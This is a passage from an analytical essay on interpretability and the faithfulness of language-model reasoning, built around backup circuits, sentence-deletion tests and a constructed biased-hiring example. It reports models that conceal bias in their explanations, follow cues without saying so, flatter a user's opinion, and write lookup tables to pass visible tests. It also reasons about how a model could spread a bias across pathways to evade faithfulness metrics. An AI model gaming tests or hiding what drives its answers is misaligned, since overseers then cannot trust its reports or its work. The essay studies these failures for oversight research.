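Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues used to identify GPT-2's backup heads, can find B and C. It ranks each component u by how much its effect grows after the removal of a known set S of main components:

growth(u) = effect of ablating u once S is gone − effect of ablating u with S in place

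With A as the known set, B and C each have a growth of 1. The calculation also takes little compute, since scoring the 141 heads outside GPT-2's main three requires 284 evaluations.

Gong and colleagues tested whether damaging the model anywhere would make the same backup heads look important. From 5,000 random trios of heads, they selected the 16 that most resembled the three main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these trios identified the backup heads with a score of 0.40, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.94 for removing the main heads.

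They also tested whether the method made the circuit a better description of the model. They removed the main heads from both the full model and the circuit, then compared the resulting changes in logit difference. The two changes differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the most growth. For the circuit that Wang and colleagues had documented by hand, the changes differed by 0.30.

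The evidence outside this one circuit is weaker. Across 12 test cases covering four kinds of mechanism, the correlation between a head's growth and the amount of repair it did was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In three of the eight other models, adding the next heads of the same type as the main ones did at least as well as the method.

The researcher must also choose the main set, and that choice affects which backups the method can reveal. If there are two equal copies, removing either one exposes the other. But if there are three, A, B and C, removing A exposes neither B nor C, because either can still produce the answer when the researcher ablates the other. The researcher would have to remove two copies to find the third, and trying every possible set would again take exponentially many tests. A backup found this way may also have been dormant in the original run.

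### Deleting steps from written reasoning

Outsiders can't ablate the components of a closed model, but they can delete sentences from its written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models on up to six tasks. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that produce the answer when the model sees only that sentence. The final score is

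necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When judging whether film reviews were positive, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, so its score was almost zero. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, for a score of 0.87. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative and reasoning like o4-mini's genuine.

The paper acknowledges the objection that if a model had several routes to an answer, its reasoning steps would look decorative even if it used every route. It replies that if a model has k independent routes, each sufficient, then deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. It concludes that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number for deciding whether a review is positive.

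The reply gets the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to explain a necessity that low. If the reasoning contains two separate arguments and either one would produce the answer, deleting any single step leaves at least one argument intact, so necessity is zero.

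In the same study, Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of school mathematics problems correctly without written reasoning and 96% with it, but deleting a single sentence of the reasoning changed its answer in only 1.4% of cases. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and conclude that the specific steps are interchangeable. Redundant reasoning would produce the same results, for example if the model stated each intermediate result twice.

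Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning therefore gives better evidence that reasoning is decorative. On the film reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 was one percentage point less accurate with reasoning than without it. However, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests of a whole chain of thought don't show how much the model depends on each step.

Two other studies suggest how much deleting one step at a time can mislead. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that more than 90% of steps could each be removed alone without changing the answer, in four models and at every level of difficulty on a mathematics test. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looked for a small set of steps that was enough to preserve the answer, and estimated that about 46% of a typical chain was redundant. The two studies are not directly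 comparable, but steps that can substitute for one another would create this kind of gap.

The second estimate also depends on what counts as a step. Redundancy was 33% when the researchers deleted whole paragraphs, 46% for numbered steps and 51% for sentences. It was lower on hard problems (34%) than on easy ones (58%).

Shapley values would treat redundant steps more fairly because they include the cases in which a step's substitute is missing, and they are practical to compute for short chains. But they would still describe only how the answer depends on the text, and a single sentence can affect the answer through several internal pathways.

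### Testing the tests

Many measures of faithfulness disagree, so it would help to test them on cases where the right verdict is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by editing what models believed. They made one version of a model believe that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another version believe that she is a lawyer. Both versions should say no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

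A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The table shows how often four measures did so, counting ties as half, first for Qwen2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Fact checking | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
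| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots did best overall, but only when Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the answer's score fell. On fact checking with Qwen, that version scored 0.83, while a version that recorded only whether the answer changed scored 0.50.

The poor result for simulatability is weak evidence about the behavioural standard, because the observer only had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations point to "no". A related question such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would be enough to distinguish the two versions of the model, and Mayne and colleagues tested predictions of answers to related questions.

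The edits are a weak point. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava inserted the false fact into the prompt instead of changing the network's weights, so the model may have kept using what it learned in training. They checked whether the faithful explanation was more natural than the unfaithful one for each edited model. It nearly always was on fact checking, but less than half the time on a fourth task, analogies, and they consider the analogy results unreliable.

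The analogy task also shows why this benchmark can't be used to choose between the standards. A model completing "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to ..." could answer France because Paris is the capital or because it is a French city. When both relations hold in the model, neither explanation is clearly unfaithful, so the test has to use a model edited to make another city the capital, leaving the French-city relation as the only good reason for the answer. The benchmark therefore measures whether a metric rejects a false explanation, but not how it scores a true but incomplete one.

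### Does there have to be one right account?

Realists hold that a network runs a particular computation, so if rival accounts remain, researchers have not yet done enough experiments. The two-copy example fits this view well, since {A, B} was the correct circuit all along and the right experiment revealed it. Researchers are also better placed than neuroscientists to run such experiments, because they can read and change every value in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, though it doesn't reject realism.

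On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a tool for predicting or controlling a model, and several explanations can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions. They also cite a dispute about experiments that may activate dormant pathways. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresented the mechanism, and defenders replied that the explanations could still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

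Each reading seems right about part of the problem. Whether B was active in a given run is a matter of fact that a researcher can settle by reading B's value. But researchers have to choose how finely to divide the network and how small a contribution to ignore, and further experiments won't settle those choices. The standards that match explanations to mechanisms need both the facts and the choices, so a verdict under any of them depends on choices that researchers should state.

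*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the circuits that fit the evidence instead of picking one. For the ordinary test of the two-copy network, that means reporting that either pathway is sufficient and that the data fit both. An auditor worried about a particular pathway could then check whether it appears in all, some or none of the reported circuits. If it appears in all of them, an explanation that omits it is hard to defend as complete. If it appears in only some, the auditor needs another experiment before calling the omission unfaithful.

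## How the standards judge one biased decision and what they reward

Researchers could agree on every pathway behind an answer and still disagree about whether an explanation was faithful, because people want explanations for different purposes. A constructed hiring case shows this clearly because its mechanism is not in doubt.

Suppose a model must choose Daniel or Priya for a job. Daniel's qualifications add 3 points to the logit for his name, and a separate pathway adds 2 because he is a man. The logit for Priya's name is 1.5 throughout. The model chooses Daniel by 5 to 1.5. He would still win with only the 3 points for his qualifications or only the 2 for his gender, so either pathway is sufficient. With the logit as the value function, his qualifications get 60% of the credit and his gender gets 40%.

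The model could cite only his qualifications, cite only his gender, or cite both and say that either would have been enough. The judgments in the table use a required lead of 10% for a dominant pathway and a threshold of 20%.

| Standard | Qualifications only | Gender only | Both, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant pathway | Passes: they have the most credit, with a lead of 20% | Fails: gender has less credit | Passes: it includes the leading pathway |
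| Every pathway above the threshold | Fails: it omits gender, at 40% | Fails: it omits qualifications, at 60% | Passes: it omits nothing |
| Any sufficient pathway | Passes: 3 beats 1.5 | Passes: 2 beats 1.5 | Passes: it gives two separate sufficient reasons |
| Predicting behaviour | Right if gender changes, wrong if the qualifications go | Right if the qualifications go, wrong if gender changes | Right in both cases |

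Only the threshold standard clearly rejects "qualifications only", the explanation a biased model would most likely give. GPT-3.5 gave a similar explanation in Matton and colleagues' nurse-hiring question, citing skills and never gender.

Some of these verdicts depend on how credit is measured. If the only outcome measured is whether Daniel wins, the two pathways get equal credit and neither dominates. A threshold on leave-one-out effects, like the one in a hint test, would not require the model to mention gender.

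### Which applicants to test

The behavioural verdict depends on how the researchers change Daniel's application.

| What they remove | Daniel's score | Model chooses | "Qualifications only" predicts | "Gender only" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | Daniel | Daniel | Priya |
| Qualifications | 2 | Daniel | Priya | Daniel |
| Both | 0 | Priya | Priya | Priya |

Removing gender alone leaves the decision unchanged, as the explanation "qualifications only" predicts. Removing the qualifications alone also leaves the decision unchanged, but the explanation predicts incorrectly that it would change. A fairness test would naturally focus on gender. If 90 of 100 test inputs removed gender and 10 removed the qualifications, "qualifications only" would be right 90% of the time even though it omits the bias.

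The explanation that mentions both factors gets every row right, but only because it specifies that either was enough. If the model wrote "because of his qualifications and his gender", a reader might reasonably conclude that Daniel needed both, and would then predict Priya in every row. That prediction is right in one row out of three, while "qualifications only" is right in two. Suppose an observer with no explanation already expects the model to choose Daniel whenever he is qualified. The normalised gain is then 0 for "qualifications only", 1 for the precise account of both factors and −1 for the loosely worded one, so a model that disclosed its bias could score worse than one that concealed it.

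A behavioural test therefore needs inputs that change suspected factors together as well as separately. The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty factors have 190 pairs, and testing only pairs would still miss cases where three factors can substitute for one another.

Testing close decisions takes less work. Suppose an applicant's qualifications can add anything from 0 to 3 points. A man then beats Priya however many points his qualifications add, while a woman needs more than 1.5 points from hers. Changing Daniel's gender doesn't expose the bias because he still wins, but the same change reverses the decision for an applicant whose qualifications add only 1 point. A stronger rival would also expose the bias, because Daniel would need both pathways to beat anyone who scored between 3 and 5.

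Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on real models in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model proposed features that might affect a decision and edited applications to strengthen or weaken one feature at a time. They counted a feature as a hidden bias if the edits shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cited the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. On 1,336 pairings of résumés and jobs, they found unstated gender effects in five of seven models. All the effects favoured women, and most were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

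Arcuschin and colleagues say that pairs of applications with the same decision provide no evidence of influence. Daniel's case would be such a pair, even though his gender added 2 points. With enough applications, the search would probably still detect his model's bias, because some decisions would be close enough for gender to change them. It could have more trouble with signals that substitute for each other. Some of its edits changed only pronouns and others only first names, so a model might still have inferred the applicant's gender from the one left unchanged.

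The search also counts a feature as cited when the reasoning dismisses it as "not a factor". An explanation that falsely denied using gender could therefore pass the filter, even though a false denial is worse for someone looking for bias than no mention of gender.

### An influence that leaves no trace in the decisions

Fuentes and Mueller describe what may be a real counterpart to Daniel's case in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026). They averaged a model's internal activity over statements by experts, such as that they had studied a topic for years, and subtracted the average over statements by novices. The difference is a direction in the network that seems to represent competence. They then asked three small models to judge 111 résumés for an IT job, each bearing a name that signalled gender and race.

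Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activity towards the expert end raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%. Fuentes and Mueller report that the models' competence scores differed between demographic groups, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that tests of behaviour alone can underestimate bias.

This is weaker evidence than the constructed case, because a large artificial push can change decisions even if the natural differences between groups are too small to matter. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than accepted ones, which suggests the model relied more on something else. The evidence on gender and race is also uneven, since the summary of a related experiment with professional questions reports no significant differences for either. The study does show why an overseer might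 want internal measurements even when the decisions look fair.

### What an overseer, an engineer and a user need

For an overseer looking for improper influence, Daniel's case resembles Lisa's college admission. "Qualifications only" is an acceptable explanation of why he won, but it leaves out the extra points the model gives men.

The threshold standard suits an overseer of the whole system best, provided the credit measure detects contributions that weren't decisive. The overseer should list protected features without assuming whether the bias helps or harms a particular group. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that the models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. An overseer who looked only for discrimination against women would have missed all three biases.

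An engineer repairing a fault needs to know which pathways contributed, that they can substitute for each other, where they are in the network, and whether any dormant backup could take over. Suppose Daniel's degree is forged and the engineer stops the model from giving him credit for it. The model still chooses him because of his gender. If the engineer instead removes the gender pathway, Daniel's case can't show whether the repair worked, because the model would choose him either way. An account of the dominant pathway alone would be a poor guide to the repair. Of the threshold rules, the one that includes any pathway that adds enough to some set of the others comes closest to providing what the engineer needs.

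A rule such as "it prefers men unless the woman is much better qualified" may be enough for a recruiter to predict the model's next choice without knowing about pathways or logits. The behavioural standard rewards such rules. The test inputs should resemble the applicants the recruiter sees. If every man who applies is as well qualified as Daniel and every rival scores 1.5, "qualifications only" predicts every choice correctly and is shorter than the full account. It would fail once the recruiter began receiving weaker applications.

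### What a model could learn from each standard

These differences matter more if developers use a standard as a reward in training. A model can then earn a higher score by changing either its explanations or how it reaches its answers. The predictions below are inferences from applying the four definitions to Daniel's case.

The dominant-pathway standard doesn't reward the model for mentioning gender. The model could keep giving men extra points as long as their qualifications contributed clearly more to its decisions than gender did.

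The threshold standard does reward mentioning gender. It would also reward reducing gender's share to below 20%, which is good if the influence really shrinks. But the model could also get below 20% by splitting the 2 points equally among three pathways. Each would have about 13% of the credit, so the explanation could omit all three even though the bias was as strong as before.

The any-sufficient standard rewards citing qualifications as much as citing gender, so any other pressure would determine which one a model cites. Human raters would presumably prefer qualifications. The standard might even encourage a model to maintain a respectable pathway so that it can cite that pathway instead of the biased one. In Daniel's case, the respectable pathway would need to add only slightly more than 1.5 points.

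Under the behavioural standard, what a model learns depends on the test inputs. Hase and Potts trained models on this standard by rewarding them for acknowledging a cue's influence in their reasoning when the cue had changed the answer, and for not claiming that influence when it hadn't. In Daniel's case, this reward would probably discourage any mention of gender, because removing his gender doesn't change the decision.

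When a single cue changed the answer, the training worked well. On logic questions, a monitor detected 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12% before, with false alarms below 3%. The training aimed to make models admit to following cues rather than stop following them. In one example, gpt-oss-120b argued that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion, and answered that eating it was fine.

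The improvement was much smaller for cues against an answer. A score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. If the same is true in hiring, training may do less to reveal a penalty for disability than a bonus for gender, though Hase and Potts did not test this.

Hase and Potts also show that training can affect the answers instead of the explanations. On two of the four sets of general questions, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict even without its reasoning. They also saw no transfer between training on cues and training on general questions.

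### Training models to predict interventions

A developer could instead train a model directly on the results of experiments inside the network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by fine-tuning one model, the explainer, to answer questions about another, the target. In the main comparison, the explainer started as a copy of the target, whose weights stayed fixed.

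For one task, the target read a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. Li and colleagues replaced its internal activity at one token, across a block of layers, with activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be. Most replacements have no effect, so they balanced the examples to keep the explainer from scoring well by always predicting no change.

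In the other intervention task, the target answered a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the explainer predicted what would happen without the hint. The table shows how often explainers got the whole prediction right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
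| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. When the task was to explain Llama, Llama scored 48.6% on internal replacements and 63.8% on hints, while Qwen scored 41.7% and 56.7%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own computations. However, Qwen still scored 59.9% on the replacement task when it was trained without seeing the replacement activity, so much of its success evidently came from the wording of the prompt and the location of the change.

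The training target is a version of the behavioural standard, since the explainer is rewarded for predicting outcomes. It extends that standard to changes inside the network, which the usual test does not cover. The hint task also resembles the threshold standard as applied in a hint test, because the explainer must predict a leave-one-out effect.

For that reason, an explainer could answer correctly about Daniel without revealing the bias. It would say that the choice would stay the same without his gender, and also without his qualifications. Both answers would also be correct if neither factor had mattered and Daniel had won for some other reason. Only a question about removing both factors distinguishes the cases. Adding such questions to the training data seems a natural extension, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

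Correct answers also don't prove that a model is reading its own pathways. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report simple internal values, such as the activity of one neuron at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the true values well on normal text, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often did not match the new one, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the value from other information that usually accompanied it.

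Training on replaced values as well as natural ones made the reports follow the neuron much more closely, but this didn't extend to neurons or layers absent from training. Tang and colleagues add that their test could miss a real dependence because of self-repair. In the hiring case, a model that had learned to use only the type of job to decide whether to admit gender bias might keep admitting it after an engineer removed the gender pathway.

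### Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, take a different approach by asking whether information reaches the answer through the written reasoning. With P as the prompt, C as the chain of thought and A as the answer, they define three properties:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
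- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

H measures uncertainty, and I measures shared information. Sufficiency here is a property of the text, so it differs from the sufficiency of a pathway.

They estimate sufficiency by measuring how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading only the reasoning. For the other two properties, they mainly measure how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in each token's representation. If the prompt's tokens account for a large share of this sensitivity, that suggests the model bypasses the reasoning, while a large share from the reasoning's tokens suggests the model uses it.

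As a check, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The sensitivity measures and the uncertainty measure also rated Qwen as more faithful, but an alternative measure of necessity, which blocked the answer's access to the reasoning, rated DeepSeek as more faithful. Comparing only two models is fairly weak validation.

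Jia and colleagues then used the idea in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They kept the rewards the same and changed how the model learned from them. One method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the written reasoning contribute directly to the changes in the model's weights. Two others block the direct connection from the prompt to the answer during the update, either entirely (Update Mask) or only in the learning signal (Gradient Mask). The fourth, FACT, disturbs the model's representation of the prompt.

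The first experiment gave a small Gemma model arithmetic problems with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, usually without mentioning it. All four methods increased mentions, and CoT Gradient also made the model noticeably more accurate when the guess was wrong. The count of mentions is loose because it includes any reasoning that contains the guessed number, which a correct calculation would often contain too. In a more convincing test, the researchers altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning. Ordinary training made the answer depend increasingly on the prompt, while CoT Gradient and the two masks largely prevented this.

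In the second experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They learned to write lookup tables of the expected results. Almost all of their programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never revealed that they were using lookup tables. With CoT Gradient, Update Mask or FACT, the reasoning often revealed it, but the models kept cheating.

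The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without any hints and added wrong hints only afterwards. The model followed them no less often after CoT Gradient than after ordinary training. But when the model trained with CoT Gradient followed a hint, its reasoning reflected this in about 90% of cases by the looser measure, while under ordinary training the rate fell.

For an overseer, a visible shortcut is a real improvement over a hidden one. An engineer still has to remove it.

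However, the three properties don't guarantee that the reasoning mentions every influence. I(P; A | C) can't exceed H(A | C), so these definitions count any text that fully determines the answer as complete. If the model writes "Daniel has the better qualifications, so choose Daniel", the text counts as complete even though it doesn't mention gender. The sensitivity measure might still detect a direct effect of gender on the answer, but it could miss the bias if gender acted through the text, for instance by making the model describe Daniel's qualifications more warmly. The answer would then depend on the reasoning, as the training is meant to ensure.

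This is an inference about a constructed case, but related experiments make it plausible. Zaman and Srivastava found that a professor's opinion could influence answers through reasoning that never mentioned the professor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ablated internal concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. This often sharply reduced the answer's probability, but in a case study the reasoning did not always mention the important concepts.

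A developer who wants the model to disclose its use of gender would probably have to reward disclosure directly, and check its accuracy using close decisions and combined changes. Jia and colleagues say their methods could in principle work alongside such rewards, because the methods change only how the model learns from a reward.
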